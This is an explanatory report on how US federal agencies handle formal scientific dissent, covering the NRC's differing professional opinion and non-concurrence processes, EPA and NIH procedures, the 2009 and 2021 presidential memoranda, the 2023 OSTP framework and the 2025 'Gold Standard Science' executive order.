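# Scientific integrity policies and differing professional opinion procedures in US agencies

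## What formal scientific dissent is and which rules govern it

Formal scientific dissent is a written objection that a government scientist or engineer files, under a set procedure, against a technical finding of their own agency. US federal agencies have two kinds of rules for it. Scientific integrity policies forbid improper interference with scientific work. More than 20 departments and agencies had one by 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service primer *Federal Scientific Integrity Policies* (Gallo, 2022). Fewer agencies have a differing professional opinion procedure, which gives honest disagreement a formal review and a written record. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian nuclear plants, has one, as do the Department of Energy and parts of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a looser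 set of recommended steps.

### One calculation, four situations

Suppose the NRC has approved a calculation showing that a plant's backup batteries can run its cooling pumps for four hours after a power failure. An inspector reworks the figures and gets three. If the results differ only because the original analyst made a more optimistic assumption about how batteries age, nobody has broken a rule. The inspector has a differing scientific opinion, the broad term in scientific integrity policies for a good-faith disagreement among an agency's scientists about data, methods or conclusions. At the NRC, the inspector can file it as a differing professional opinion (DPO), a formal written disagreement with the agency's established position. The agency must review and answer it.

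The case would be different if the colleague had also got three hours at first, and a manager had ordered a change to four so that a license could go out on time. That would be inappropriate influence, meaning an attempt to shape scientific work or its reporting against accepted methods and without scientific justification. It is called political interference when political officials do it, or when anyone does it for political reasons. The usual route is a scientific integrity complaint, an allegation that someone broke the agency's policy. The agency's scientific integrity officer receives and assesses these complaints. Sometimes the inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog, takes the case. The Interior Department's inspector general investigated Julie MacDonald, a deputy assistant secretary whom staff accused of bullying them into altering biological findings. The office reviewed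 20 endangered-species decisions and concluded in 2008 that MacDonald's influence had potentially jeopardized 13 of them. EPA and its inspector general argued for more than two years before the agency accepted that concerns about political interference should go to the inspector general (Borst, 2025, *EPA cedes to watchdog on political interference in science*).

In a third version, the batteries breach a condition of the plant's license, and the inspector's managers know it and do nothing. The inspector is then reporting illegality or danger. Such a report can be a protected disclosure, which means federal law forbids retaliation against the employee for making it. It can go to the inspector general, to Congress or to the Office of Special Counsel, the independent agency that handles federal whistleblower cases.

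Finally, the inspector may accept the four-hour figure but think the NRC should require eight. This is a disagreement with a policy choice about how much safety margin is worth its cost. Agencies treat such disagreements very differently. The NRC's DPO directive (2023) covers technical, legal and policy positions. EPA's *Approaches for Expressing and Resolving Differing Scientific Opinions* (2020) excludes "policy options or decisions", so an EPA scientist who accepted the toxicology but wanted a stricter limit on a pollutant could not use it.

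### What happens on the wrong route

Agencies usually reject an objection filed through the wrong channel without reviewing the science. At the NRC, a program manager screens each submission and rejects allegations of fraud, misconduct or reprisal, which should go to the inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel. But the NRC must tell the employee why it rejected the submission and where to go next.

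The easiest mistake for a dissenter is to accuse a colleague of misconduct. The federal definition of research misconduct covers fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, but not honest error or differences of opinion. An inspector who accuses the colleague of falsifying the battery figures, when the only evidence is a bad assumption, will lose even if the recalculation is sound. Integrity complaints have a similar limit. Gallo quotes the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has campaigned hard against political interference, as saying that differing informed opinions on the science do not signal a loss of scientific integrity.

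Gallo notes that the choice of route can also change who investigates an allegation and what rights of appeal exist. Officials often have to decide whether an allegation falls under the integrity policy or a neighboring rule, such as one on conflicts of interest or data quality. Many staff ask for advice before they file. In fiscal 2020, EPA's scientific integrity program received 56 requests for advice and 17 new allegations, and it settled many of the problems informally. EPA records covering 2018 to mid-2021, obtained by the advocacy group Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), list 35 formal allegations. Of these, 22 were still open, 12 had been closed or referred elsewhere, and one had been substantiated. It is unclear how many of the 12 had been filed through the wrong route, and the large number still open suggests slow handling as much as weak complaints.

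The line between a policy choice and interference is the hardest to draw. The Union of Concerned Scientists holds that an official who ignores the science has not necessarily violated scientific integrity, unless the law requires a decision based on science alone. It reads the Endangered Species Act and the Clean Air Act as requiring this. In 2011 Kathleen Sebelius, then secretary of health and human services, revoked an FDA decision that would have allowed over-the-counter sale of emergency contraception without age restrictions. Her action looked like a policy choice, but two years later a federal judge overturned it as politically motivated and scientifically unjustified. An FDA scientist who objected in 2011 would have had trouble knowing which kind of complaint to make.

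### How a document gets signed, and where dissent can enter

Most agency findings are documents. A team drafts the text, other specialists comment, and some drafts go to peer review. Successive levels of management then approve the document, an official signs it, and the agency issues or publishes it. People can dissent at almost any of these stages, but the procedure depends on the stage.

Agencies want staff to discuss disagreements while a document is being drafted. EPA asks them to settle a difference within the team if they can, and then to bring in outside experts or managers. Instead of choosing one view, the team may set out both with their reasons or recommend more technical work. If the disagreement remains, the next step depends on whether the document goes to peer review. The model policy in the National Science and Technology Council's *A Framework for Federal Scientific Integrity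 Policy and Practice* (2023) allows an agency to put the dispute to the peer reviewers and make the results public. Where there is no peer review, the differing opinion goes into the agency's deliberative documents, the internal papers that officials read before they decide. Equally serious objections can therefore reach very different audiences depending on whether the document is peer reviewed.

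Staff can also dissent while a draft is being approved. The NRC calls this stage concurrence. The draft circulates as a package, and the people responsible for parts of it sign to show agreement. A non-concurrence is a refusal to sign off on the draft, with written reasons, before the agency's position is final. Under the NRC's non-concurrence directive (2020), the author, anyone on the sign-off list, and anyone assigned to contribute to or review the text may refuse. The agency must complete the non-concurrence process before it issues the document, even if that delays it.

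An NRC employee who disagrees with a draft may ask to come off the sign-off list instead of filing a non-concurrence. The supervisor must then tell the signer about the disagreement, but the non-concurrence procedure does not apply. The official copy omits the employee's signature block, so later readers cannot tell from it that the employee objected.

Once the NRC has issued the document, employees can no longer file a non-concurrence but can file a DPO, since the DPO program covers only positions that staff are no longer reviewing. An employee whose objection to the draft failed may raise the same point again as a DPO. The inspector who came to the battery calculation after its approval can file only a DPO.

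EPA's scientific integrity policy (EPA, 2025) defines clearance as line management's approval of a work product before it goes outside the agency. Interference can easily happen at this stage, because a manager can delay a paper without disputing its content. The 2023 model policy therefore calls for timely clearance and a ban on unreasonable delay or suppression without scientific justification.

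### The rank of the rules

The procedures above rest on rules of very unequal strength. The table runs from the strongest to the weakest.

| Rule | Who makes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress | America COMPETES Act (2007), Whistleblower Protection Act (1989) |
| Regulation | An agency, usually after public comment | Ethics standards for executive branch employees |
| Executive order | The president | Order 14303, "Restoring Gold Standard Science" (2025) |
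| Presidential memorandum | The president | Memoranda on scientific integrity of 2009 and 2021 |
| OSTP guidance | The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) | Memorandum of December 2010, framework of 2023 |
| Department order | A cabinet department | A Department Administrative Order (DAO) of the Commerce Department |
| Bureau order | A bureau inside a department | The scientific integrity order of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration |

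A lower rule must be consistent with the higher ones. Executive orders and presidential memoranda differ more in form than in legal effect, since both are instructions from the president to agencies and a later president can withdraw either. Agencies with no parent department, such as EPA and the NRC, are not subject to department orders. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department bureau that does measurement science and does not regulate, is subject to every layer of rules, including department orders.

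Congress has legislated little about scientific dissent. The 2007 act required OSTP to write principles that would prevent the suppression or distortion of federal scientists' findings, but left their content to OSTP. Almost all the detail is in rules below the level of statute, which can change quickly. An agency can rewrite a directive about its own staff without a vote in Congress, and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make rules, exempts matters of internal management and personnel from its public comment requirement. EPA issued its 2025 policy under what it called its "housekeeping authority", the general power to run its own affairs.

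EPA's 2025 scientific integrity policy shows how quickly the rules can change. EPA released it on January 16, 2025, after consulting the public and tribal governments and drawing on more than a decade of experience with the 2012 version. On May 23 President Trump signed the order on gold standard science, which required agencies to return to the integrity policies in place on January 19, 2021. EPA's *Implementation of Gold Standard Science* (2026) describes how the agency is carrying out the order. The new policy was still on EPA's website in late July. E&E News' *EPA deletes Biden-era scientific integrity policy* reports that EPA soon removed it, and that a spokesperson confirmed the agency was revoking it and reinstating the 2012 version. Smaller changes attract no news, such as the NRC's (2025) revision in August 2025 of the directive that governs its whole system of directives, made partly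 to remove references to its union contract after an executive order on labor relations.

Regulations are normally slower to make and undo, but a regulation offers less protection than its legal rank suggests when the agency no longer wants to defend it. EPA took public comments in the spring of 2020 on a rule about transparency in the science behind major regulations, and published the final rule on January 6, 2021. By February 1, a federal court had struck it down at the request of EPA itself, which was by then under a new president.

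The lower rules also seldom give employees rights they can enforce in court. EPA's 2020 document on differing opinions disclaims any right enforceable against the United States, its agencies or its officers. If managers ignored the recommended steps, a scientist could complain inside the agency or to the inspector general, but would struggle to get a court to enforce them. Promises of protection have the same weakness. EPA's 2012 policy extends whistleblower protections to employees who express a differing scientific opinion, but the statute is narrower. According to EPA's inspector general's office, it protects even a disclosure about censored research only if the employee reasonably believes that the censorship breaks a law or rule, amounts to serious mismanagement, waste or misuse of power, or poses a real and identifiable danger to public health or safety. An internal policy cannot amend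 a statute, and PEER argues that EPA's policy gives dissenting scientists no identifiable legal protection.

### Five tests for a dissent procedure

Procedures with similar names can differ greatly in what they offer a dissenter. Five questions help compare them: who may file, who decides, whether the agency must answer in writing, whether it keeps and publishes the record, and what happens to the dissenter.

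Eligibility rules can exclude the person who finds an error. The NRC accepts DPOs from employees and contractors, but contractors may not appeal or use the non-concurrence process. EPA's 2020 text covers only employees "substantively engaged in the science", which requires more than attending meetings or being on a mailing list. The online version of EPA's *Approaches for Expressing and Resolving Differing Scientific Opinions* also covers scientists who used to be engaged in the work, but an outsider who checked the figures would still have difficulty qualifying.

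At the NRC, a panel of experts independent of the issue examines a DPO, and then an office director, a regional administrator or one of their deputies rules on it. EPA's integrity officials may advise and mediate but do not decide the science, so much is left to the managers responsible for the product. Integrity complaints also raise a question of independence, because the 2023 framework gave oversight of integrity policies to a senior career employee, while under the 2025 order a "senior appointee" administers enforcement inside each agency, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker* (2025).

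The NRC must give the submitter a written decision and its rationale, while EPA only encourages policy makers to explain their final decision to people who formally disagreed.

An agency may record a dissent without publishing it. The NRC stores completed DPO case files in its document system, and a submitter may ask for public release, which management can grant in full, grant with redactions or refuse. A dissent in EPA's deliberative papers reaches the decision maker, but people outside the agency may never see it.

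The last test is the hardest to apply from the text of a rule, because nearly every procedure forbids reprisal. Unlike retaliation, some consequences are ordinary and open. For example, an NRC employee who loses a DPO must still carry out the work that follows from the decision. The EPA Office of Inspector General has issued five investigation reports on the cases of five scientists who said officials retaliated against them for expressing differing scientific opinions, although EPA policy had promised them protection since 2012.

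## The 2009 and 2021 presidential memoranda and the 2023 framework

Most federal scientific integrity policies derive from a two-page memorandum that President Obama signed on March 9, 2009. It dealt mainly with interference by officials, as did President Biden's 2021 memorandum and the model policy that the White House gave agencies in 2023. The documents did not address honest disagreement among scientists until later, and then only briefly.

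### Complaints under Bush, and Obama's six principles

The complaints that led to Obama's 2009 memorandum dated from George W. Bush's presidency. Democratic staff on the House Committee on Government Reform compiled a report on politics and science in the administration in August 2003, and the Union of Concerned Scientists published its own investigation in March 2004. Gallo lists what critics have alleged under presidents of both parties: packing advisory committees with one viewpoint, harassing individual scientists, appointing officials with serious conflicts of interest, improperly editing scientific documents, and using the budget to delay policies based on science. John Marburger, Bush's OSTP director, responded to Congress's 2007 instruction with a memorandum in May 2008 that committed the government to "a culture of scientific openness". His memorandum dealt with the release of research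 results, while Obama's also covered how agencies hire scientists and use their work.

Obama (2009), in *Memorandum on Scientific Integrity*, told agencies that political officials should not suppress or alter scientific findings, and set out six principles:

1. Agencies should choose and keep scientific staff for their knowledge, credentials, experience and integrity.
2. Each agency should have rules and procedures that protect its scientific process.
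3. Science that officials consider in policy decisions should go through established checks, including peer review where appropriate, and agencies should represent it accurately when they apply the law.
4. Agencies should publish the findings they considered or relied on in policy decisions, unless the law restricts disclosure.
5. Each agency should have procedures to identify and address cases where someone may have compromised the science.
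6. Agencies should adopt whatever further procedures they need, including "any appropriate whistleblower protections".

None of the six principles covers honest disagreement between scientists. The fifth comes closest, but it applies when something may have gone wrong with the scientific process. The inspector whose battery calculation differs from a colleague's only in its assumptions has no such problem to report. The memorandum also created no right enforceable in court.

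### OSTP's guidance of December 2010

Obama gave the OSTP director 120 days, until July 2009, to recommend presidential action to guarantee scientific integrity across the executive branch. John Holdren, the director, issued a memorandum on December 17, 2010, more than 17 months late. It gave guidance to agency heads instead of proposing an action for the president to sign.

The guidelines issued under Obama's 2009 memorandum were poorly received. Republicans on the House Committee on Science thought them very similar to those already in place and asked why they had taken so long. PEER's *New Obama Science Integrity Guidance* criticized them as vague and contradictory, objected that they set no timetable, and warned that agencies could read them as new limits on what scientists may say. The memorandum itself was partly responsible for these problems. *The New Scientific Integrity Guidelines*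 (2011), a commentary published soon afterwards, described it as "long on hortatory language, and short on detail".

Holdren's guidance covered the foundations of scientific integrity, public communications, federal advisory committees, and the professional development of government scientists. Parts of it were specific. For example, agencies were to publish the conflict-of-interest waivers they gave to advisory committee members, and to treat a committee's report as the committee's own findings, which officials could not revise. But Holdren allowed that agencies' different missions "may necessitate distinct mechanisms" for carrying out the guidance as a whole.

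There was a case for this discretion, since a weather service, a drug regulator and a research-funding foundation produce very different documents, and political pressure reaches them at different points. But it also meant that the value of the guidance depended on what each agency chose to write. The Interior Department issued the first policy in January 2011. Holdren then set a deadline for the rest, and 20 federal bodies submitted final or near-final drafts, according to the White House's *Scientific Integrity Policies Increasingly in Place*. In the same document, Holdren described the 2010 guidance as the minimum that the administration expected.

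### How the agencies' policies differed

Agencies did not agree on what scientific integrity was. Gallo found that some had defined it, some had defined only its loss, and others had no definition and listed their existing policies and principles instead. The Agriculture Department had one of the fuller versions, which listed ways to compromise scientific integrity, including misrepresenting the uncertainties in a scientific product and using science that no longer reflects current knowledge. A manager there who cut the error bars from a summary would have broken a written rule, while a scientist objecting to the same cut at an agency with no definition would first have had to argue that it was a question of integrity.

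The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found in 2019 that most of the agencies it reviewed had taken no steps to monitor or evaluate how they carried out their scientific integrity policies. In 2022 it found that four health agencies, including the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), had no well-defined procedure for reporting or addressing political interference.

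The most detailed comparison is the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Strengthening Scientific Integrity at Federal Agencies* (MacKinney 2020), which graded 20 departments and agencies green, yellow or red on ten criteria, using the documents each had put online. An agency got a green on differing scientific opinions if it explicitly acknowledged that such opinions matter and outlined a procedure for resolving them, with clear guidance for employees. It got a yellow for doing only one of these and a red for doing neither. It got a green on allegations if it explained how and when to file one, covered a broad range of abuses, and outlined the investigation. The table counts the grades on the four criteria that matter most to a dissenter.

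| Criterion | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit scientific integrity policy | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Clearly designated integrity officer or office | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Clear procedure for integrity allegations | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| Policy on differing scientific opinions | 3 | 9 | 8 |

The Department of Energy, EPA and the FDA received the three green ratings for differing opinions. None of the nine agencies rated yellow had a clear procedure for resolving scientific disagreements. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, for example, encouraged staff to air "minority opinions" and assured them that there were ways to resolve conflicts, but didn't describe any. The Interior Department received a yellow for a code of conduct in which scientists promise to welcome constructive criticism. NIST was one of the agencies rated red.

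Three out of 20 is probably a slight undercount. MacKinney gave the NRC a red after looking at its information quality program, but did not mention its DPO program, which is a much fuller dissent procedure than EPA's. Including the NRC would bring the count to four. EPA's green was generous, since MacKinney credited the agency with a workable outline while noting that it had apparently not published the "transparent mechanism" for differing opinions that its own policy promised. A red could also mean only that a document had disappeared from a website, as the Labor Department's integrity policy had.

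No agency received a green rating for both allegations and differing opinions. The Department of Energy had a clear process for differing professional opinions but a red rating for allegations. The Agriculture Department had a detailed handbook on allegations, with a flowchart, but little on scientific disagreement beyond a reminder that it is not misconduct. The Department of Energy and the NRC ran their dissent programs outside their integrity rules, and the FDA's integrity policy summarized a separate staff manual on scientific disputes. Of the four agencies with a dissent procedure, only the EPA relied on its integrity policy to supply it, which suggests that the 2010 guidance did little to spread such procedures.

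### Biden's memorandum and the task force

During the COVID-19 pandemic, journalists reported that Trump administration officials had delayed politically inconvenient CDC information or altered scientific findings in misleading ways. Biden issued a memorandum on January 27, 2021, a week after taking office, that reaffirmed the 2009 and 2010 documents and added stricter requirements. Gallo reports that agency heads had to publish a process for reporting, investigating and appealing allegations, and ensure that all employees and contractors received training. Each agency also had to name a senior career employee as its lead scientific integrity official. These requirements addressed existing gaps, since in 2020 only five of the 20 agencies MacKinney assessed had a fully satisfactory procedure for allegations, and only eight had a clearly designated officer.

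Biden also told OSTP to review whether existing policies prevented political interference, and then build a framework for assessing and improving them. An interagency task force did the review and published *Protecting the Integrity of Government Science* on January 11, 2022. The report found that policies and practices varied considerably and that there was no government-wide definition of scientific integrity. It concluded that strong policies help agencies protect their science, but that agencies needed to do more to improve their culture.

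The task force also found that violations involving high-level officials were the most problematic and the hardest to address. Even with better training or a clearer definition, an integrity official who receives a complaint about the head of the agency has to investigate their own boss.

### What the 2023 framework required

OSTP released the framework on January 12, 2023 (OSTP, 2023). A working group of the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the executive branch, wrote it. The council told agencies to adopt a single definition, under which scientific integrity means keeping to professional practices, ethical behavior, honesty and objectivity when "conducting, managing, using the results of, and communicating about science". The words "managing" and "using" extend the definition to officials who do no research themselves. The definition also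 named "inclusivity, transparency, and protection from inappropriate influence" as hallmarks of scientific integrity, and the inclusion of "inclusivity" became controversial two years later.

Agencies could adopt the council's model policy in whole or in part, but OSTP drew up a list of critical features and planned to check each agency's policy for them. An agency could choose its own wording as long as it kept the intent. OSTP (2023) also wrote a policy for its own staff.

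Under the model policy, the scientific integrity official is a senior, full-time career employee with suitable scientific credentials. With help from a committee of senior career staff, the official receives and assesses complaints, oversees the agency's response, and publishes an annual report. Larger questions about the agency's science go to the chief scientist or chief science officer, if the agency has one.

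In direct response to the task force's finding, the council created an interagency subcommittee of integrity officials to help with complaints about senior officials. An agency could use the subcommittee to seek another agency's advice. The subcommittee could also share analysis or commentary on public allegations that a single agency could not suitably handle, such as those against political appointees or integrity officials. But it had no power to decide a case, and an agency head who disagreed with its view could ignore it.

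OSTP and the subcommittee were to assess every agency every two years. Some of the critical metrics were simple checks of whether the agency had documented its procedures, trained its supervisors, and published the number and outcome of its investigations each year. Others depended on staff surveys, such as the percentage of employees who agreed that they could have open discussions "without fear of repercussions". Most of the survey measures did not exist yet. The only outcome measure the council had finished developing was the count of staff time devoted to scientific integrity.

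### The framework's text on differing opinions

The framework directed agencies to write their own dissent procedures. One paragraph of the model policy makes the integrity official responsible for developing "a transparent mechanism" through which staff can express differing scientific opinions. It encourages employees who disagree with the data, interpretations or conclusions behind a policy decision to put their view and reasons in writing. An unresolved disagreement can then go to the peer reviewers or the decision maker. Elsewhere, the model policy gives officials one year to draft and post this procedure and others on clearance, authorship and integrity complaints.

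This was more than most agencies had in 2020. A dissenter could expect a written opinion to reach someone with authority, at least when a policy decision was at stake. The text did not cover disputes about a paper or test result that no such decision relied on. The paragraph also left most of the hard questions to the agency. It did not specify who should judge the disagreement or how long that person had, and it did not require a written answer or an appeal.

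The council was much more exact about integrity complaints. The model policy calls for an initial assessment, a fact-finding process, a determination with remedies, an appeal, follow-up to check that the agency has carried out the remedies, and a report. Agencies also had to set the burden of proof and decide whether a violation must be intentional. The model policy expressly protects people who report violations in good faith, but it protects dissenters only through more general language, such as the rule that managers may not coerce scientists into changing their professional opinions.

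The council's longer list of suggested metrics includes the use of differing-opinion processes, which agencies could measure by surveying staff, but the council left this item out of the critical metrics that OSTP would use. The critical metrics did cover whether an agency had documented its procedures. An assessor relying on them might therefore have noticed that a dissent procedure was missing, but would have been less likely to notice that nobody used an existing one.

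The council would have found it hard to prescribe one detailed procedure for every agency. A regulator about to issue a license needs a quick ruling from someone independent, while a research institute can often settle a dispute with another experiment or let both sides publish. The council could still have set a minimum, such as a written answer by a fixed date, and let agencies choose who gives it. It did something similar for complaints, requiring agencies to cover a fixed list of steps but letting them design the details.

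### The NIH policy of September 2024

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) that funds and conducts biomedical research, wrote its policy under the framework. It published a draft in September 2023 and the final text, *The Scientific Integrity Policy of the National Institutes of Health* (2024), a year later. The policy took effect on December 30, 2024, three weeks before the change of president.

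NIH used much of the model policy's wording but changed the clause on differing opinions. It replaced the duty to develop a transparent mechanism with a promise that staff would be "free to express differing scientific opinions" without political interference or inappropriate influence. A separate section near the end gave the steps for handling such opinions.

The section covered researchers "substantively engaged in the science subject area", even if no policy decision depended on their work. In this respect NIH's policy was broader than the model policy. For example, it would have covered a statistician in NIH's own research program who thought a team's analysis of a drug trial understated the risk of liver damage. It would not have covered a contractor who did the same work, because NIH excluded contractors from the policy and only encouraged them to follow its principles.

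The statistician would first raise the problem with the team as soon as the difference was known. If that failed, the team could consult a manager, who could refer the matter to someone more senior if the manager had a conflict of interest or could not be impartial. If the dispute continued, the team could ask for help from the Office of Intramural Research, which oversees research in NIH's own laboratories and clinics. The scientific integrity official could get involved if someone asked, or if that office's staff had a conflict of interest.

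NIH described four satisfactory outcomes for the disagreement. The team could adopt one of the two views, run more studies, find a theory that reconciled both views, or document the disagreement for policymakers and other scientists. The stated goal was to hear and document every perspective without bias.

This is sensible advice to colleagues, and it probably describes how good research groups already behave, but it is a weak procedure. The steps could happen in any order, and almost all of them were optional. If the first conversation failed, the next steps were for "a team" to take, so a lone dissenter whose colleagues wanted to drop the subject had no clear way to pursue it. The Office of Intramural Research would help, but it did not have to rule on the dispute or answer in writing. There was no deadline and no appeal. NIH accepted that a formal process "may be necessary" when a dispute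 significantly affects public health or policy, but did not explain who would start one or how it would work.

NIH also weakened the model policy's most useful provision. Under the council's text, an unresolved opinion would appear in the decision maker's papers if there was no peer review. At NIH, documenting the disagreement for policymakers was one of several possible outcomes.

With more detailed instructions, NIH included a procedure for handling complaints in the same policy. Anyone who knew of a possible loss of scientific integrity could report it, anonymously if they wished. If no other NIH office had jurisdiction, the integrity official would assess the report and decide whether to investigate. In an investigation, a committee would interview witnesses, review documents and consult experts. The official would then make a finding, which both the complainant and the accused could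 appeal. NIH would publish the number and outcomes of investigations each year.

So the statistician would have had a real procedure to use if there was evidence that an official had ordered the team to play down the liver data, but very little to use with only a better analysis. That gives a frustrated scientist a reason to present a disagreement as interference, even though NIH warned that scientists can hold differing opinions without violating scientific integrity. NIH planned a manual chapter or further guidance to support the policy, which might have filled some of the gaps.

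### The rescission

NIH withdrew the policy on March 28, 2025, after 88 days. Its official notice, *Rescission of the Final Scientific Integrity Policy* (2025), gives the purpose as "to ensure alignment with the Administration's priorities". According to Scientific American's *Trump Administration Cancels NIH Scientific Integrity Policy*, HHS spokesperson Andrew Nixon attributed the decision to the policy's language on diversity and accused the Biden administration of having "weaponized" the policy to push "harmful DEI and gender ideology into research". Columbia Law School's *Trump Administration Withdraws NIH Scientific Integrity Policy* connects the move to an executive order of January 20, 2025 against federal diversity programs.

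The policy did describe diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility as integral to the whole scientific process, and it committed NIH to supporting researchers from a list of minority groups. Nearly all of this language came from the council's model policy, and "inclusivity" was part of the federal definition of scientific integrity. The same objection therefore applied to the policy of any agency that had followed the model policy closely.

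The stated reason does not explain why NIH withdrew the whole document. Neither the section on differing opinions nor the steps for investigating complaints mentioned diversity, so NIH could have deleted the passages it disliked and kept the rest. Liz Borkowski, a health policy researcher at George Washington University, suspected a different motive and told reporters it was natural to ask whether officials expected to violate the policy if it stayed in place, but offered no evidence of a planned violation. Nixon said HHS's own policy would protect the integrity of science at NIH.

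That departmental policy now covered NIH staff. Jennifer Jones of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that they should be able to report political interference to integrity officials inside their own agency. The notice left in force the separate policies cited in the withdrawn document, including those on research misconduct and authorship. NIH scientists therefore still had their agency's process for authorship disputes, but no longer had its written steps for disputes over whether a paper is correct. Eight weeks later, the order on gold standard science returned other agencies to the policies in place before Biden took office.

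## The 2025 "Gold Standard Science" order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14303 on May 23, 2025, and the White House published it as *Restoring Gold Standard Science*. Most of the order covers how agencies should produce, use and publish science, and only three short clauses address dissent. But it matters a good deal to dissenters because it turns many questions of scientific judgment into rules and puts a senior appointee, usually a political one, in charge of handling violations.

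### The failings it alleges

The order begins by stating that public confidence in scientists fell over the previous five years. It adds that most researchers in science and engineering believe there is a reproducibility crisis, and that data falsification by leading researchers has led to high-profile retractions. It then states that the government contributed to the problem and gives four examples.

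During the pandemic, the CDC issued guidance on reopening schools that included edits by a teachers' union. According to the order, the guidance kept many schools at least partly closed even though the evidence showed little danger to children. The National Marine Fisheries Service used a worst-case projection of the North Atlantic right whale population that it thought "very likely" wrong, and its proposed actions could have destroyed Maine's lobster fishery. Agencies also relied on a climate scenario, RCP 8.5, that assumes people will burn more coal than the estimated recoverable reserves. The Biden administration encouraged agencies to consider diversity, equity and inclusion in every part of their scientific work.

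In the order's examples about schools, whales and climate, the complaint is that an agency was too cautious, and the rules that follow have the same slant. The whale example is the best supported, since a federal appeals court overturned the fisheries service's opinion for seeking out the worst case. But it isn't an example of interference. A biologist at the service who objected to the projection would have had a differing scientific opinion, as would a climate scientist who thought RCP 8.5 unrealistic. Only the schools example resembles inappropriate influence, and there the pressure came from outside the government.

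### The nine tenets and OSTP's guidance

Section 3 of the order defined gold standard science by nine tenets and gave OSTP 30 days to explain them. In its June 23 guidance, OSTP (2025) defined each tenet and told agencies how to apply it. The table lists the main instructions.

| Tenet | What OSTP wants from agencies |
|---|---|
| Reproducible | Require clear protocols, adequate samples and proper controls |
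| Transparent | Ask grant applicants for data-sharing plans, and release data where feasible and lawful |
| Communicative of error and uncertainty | Report error margins, and discourage claims that go well beyond the data |
| Collaborative and interdisciplinary | Bring in other experts where an agency's own knowledge runs out |
| Skeptical of its findings and assumptions | Fund replication studies and challenge overinterpretation |
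| Structured for falsifiability of hypotheses | Favor studies that state in advance what would count against the hypothesis |
| Subject to unbiased peer review | Choose reviewers for expertise, independence and diversity of viewpoint |
| Accepting of negative results as positive outcomes | Expect funded projects to report null results |
| Without conflicts of interest | Require disclosure from researchers, reviewers and officials |

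Few scientists would object to most of this as a description of good practice. The tenet on skepticism is the most relevant to dissent. Under it, OSTP recommends adversarial collaborations, in which teams with rival hypotheses design a study together to test them. This could work well for two research groups that disagree about a drug's side effects and have a year to study the question. It would be little help to an employee who disagrees with a report that the agency will issue next week, and the guidance gives that employee no right to ask for such a study.

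OSTP also gave agencies 60 days to publish plans covering the tenets, metrics for adherence, staff training, the use of technology, and any difficulties. OSTP did not require the plans to include a dissent procedure or a complaints process, though other sections of the order dealt with both.

### Rules on data, uncertainty and evidence

Section 4 took effect within 30 days, before most agencies could have rewritten their policies. Its main rules are:

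- Employees may not commit scientific misconduct, which has its usual definition, or knowingly rely on its results.
- Agencies must publish the data and models behind information that they expect to have a clear and substantial effect on important policies or private decisions.
- Employees must document uncertainties, including how these carry through a model.
- They must be open about how likely their scenarios are. They should rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" assumptions only where the law requires it or where these are otherwise pertinent.
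- They must weigh the evidence as a whole, judging each piece by its quality and relevance before they reach a conclusion.
- What they tell the public must match the results of the analysis.

The publication rule limits the use of Exemption 5 of the Freedom of Information Act, which lets agencies withhold many internal papers. Employees may no longer use the exemption to withhold these models unless the agency head authorizes it in writing and notifies OSTP first. The restriction applies only to models, so if a scientist wrote a memo explaining why a model was wrong, the agency would have to release the model but could still try to withhold the memo.

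The larger change is that a difference of opinion can now become an alleged violation. Suppose a fisheries biologist assumes that fishing gear kills twice as many whales as the records show, because many carcasses sink, and a colleague finds this too pessimistic. This would have been only a disagreement under the older policies, but section 4 lets the colleague allege that the biologist broke a rule by relying on an overly precautionary assumption. The exclusion for differences of opinion does not help the biologist, because it is part of the definition of misconduct, which is separate from the rule on assumptions.

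The rules can also help a dissenter. If a manager cut the error range from the biologist's summary, the biologist could cite a presidential order that requires employees to document uncertainty. If the agency's own policy had never mentioned error ranges, this would be a better argument than any the biologist had before.

### The return to January 19, 2021

Section 5 restored the integrity policies in force on January 19, 2021, the last full day of Trump's first term, until agencies wrote new ones. Where an old policy conflicted with the order, the order prevailed. Agencies also had to undo changes they had made under Biden's 2021 memorandum, which an earlier Trump order had revoked. They had to review the regulations, guidance and scientific evaluations of the Biden years for consistency with the new rules.

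The order's effect on dissenters depended on when their agency wrote its procedure. EPA's recommended steps for differing opinions date from 2020, before the cutoff, so EPA did not have to reconsider them. An agency that first wrote a procedure under the 2023 framework did.

The Department of Energy's *DOE Scientific Integrity Policy* (2024) drew on the report of Biden's task force. In July 2025 the department replaced it with a policy based on Obama's 2009 memorandum and Holdren's 2010 guidance. The new policy repeats the "cornerstone" statement from the department's *DOE Scientific Integrity Policy* (2017), which dates from Obama's last weeks in office. Trump's first administration had inherited the 2017 policy, so going back to January 2021 had the rather odd result of returning the department to an Obama-era approach.

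The old policies mattered because the order does not expressly ban political interference or inappropriate influence, and uses neither term. The Energy Department's July 2025 policy, for example, forbids staff and political appointees from suppressing or altering findings. Such a ban lasted only if the agency included it in its next policy.

### The language on dissent

The three clauses on dissent are in section 5(b), which covers the new policies. The policies should promote open discussion, give dissenting views a hearing, and shield employees from anyone who tries to block or discourage the consideration of "alternative scientific opinions".

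These clauses in section 5(b) do not set up a procedure, since they name nobody to receive a dissenting opinion, set no deadline, and do not call for a written answer, a record or an appeal. They barely impose a duty either, because they use "should" where most of the order uses "shall", and they concern what an agency's policy ought to contain. A manager who refuses to read a dissenting memo may break the policy the agency writes to carry out section 5(b), but has not clearly broken the section itself. For the individual employee, the clauses therefore state an aim. Even the 2023 model policy went further by making an official responsible for developing a mechanism for handling dissent.

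The third clause is also narrower than it first appears, because it concerns only the consideration of objections. An agency that considers a scientist's objection, rejects it and then moves the scientist to a worse job has arguably complied. A broader reading is possible, since such a transfer would deter the next objector, but the order does not mention retaliation.

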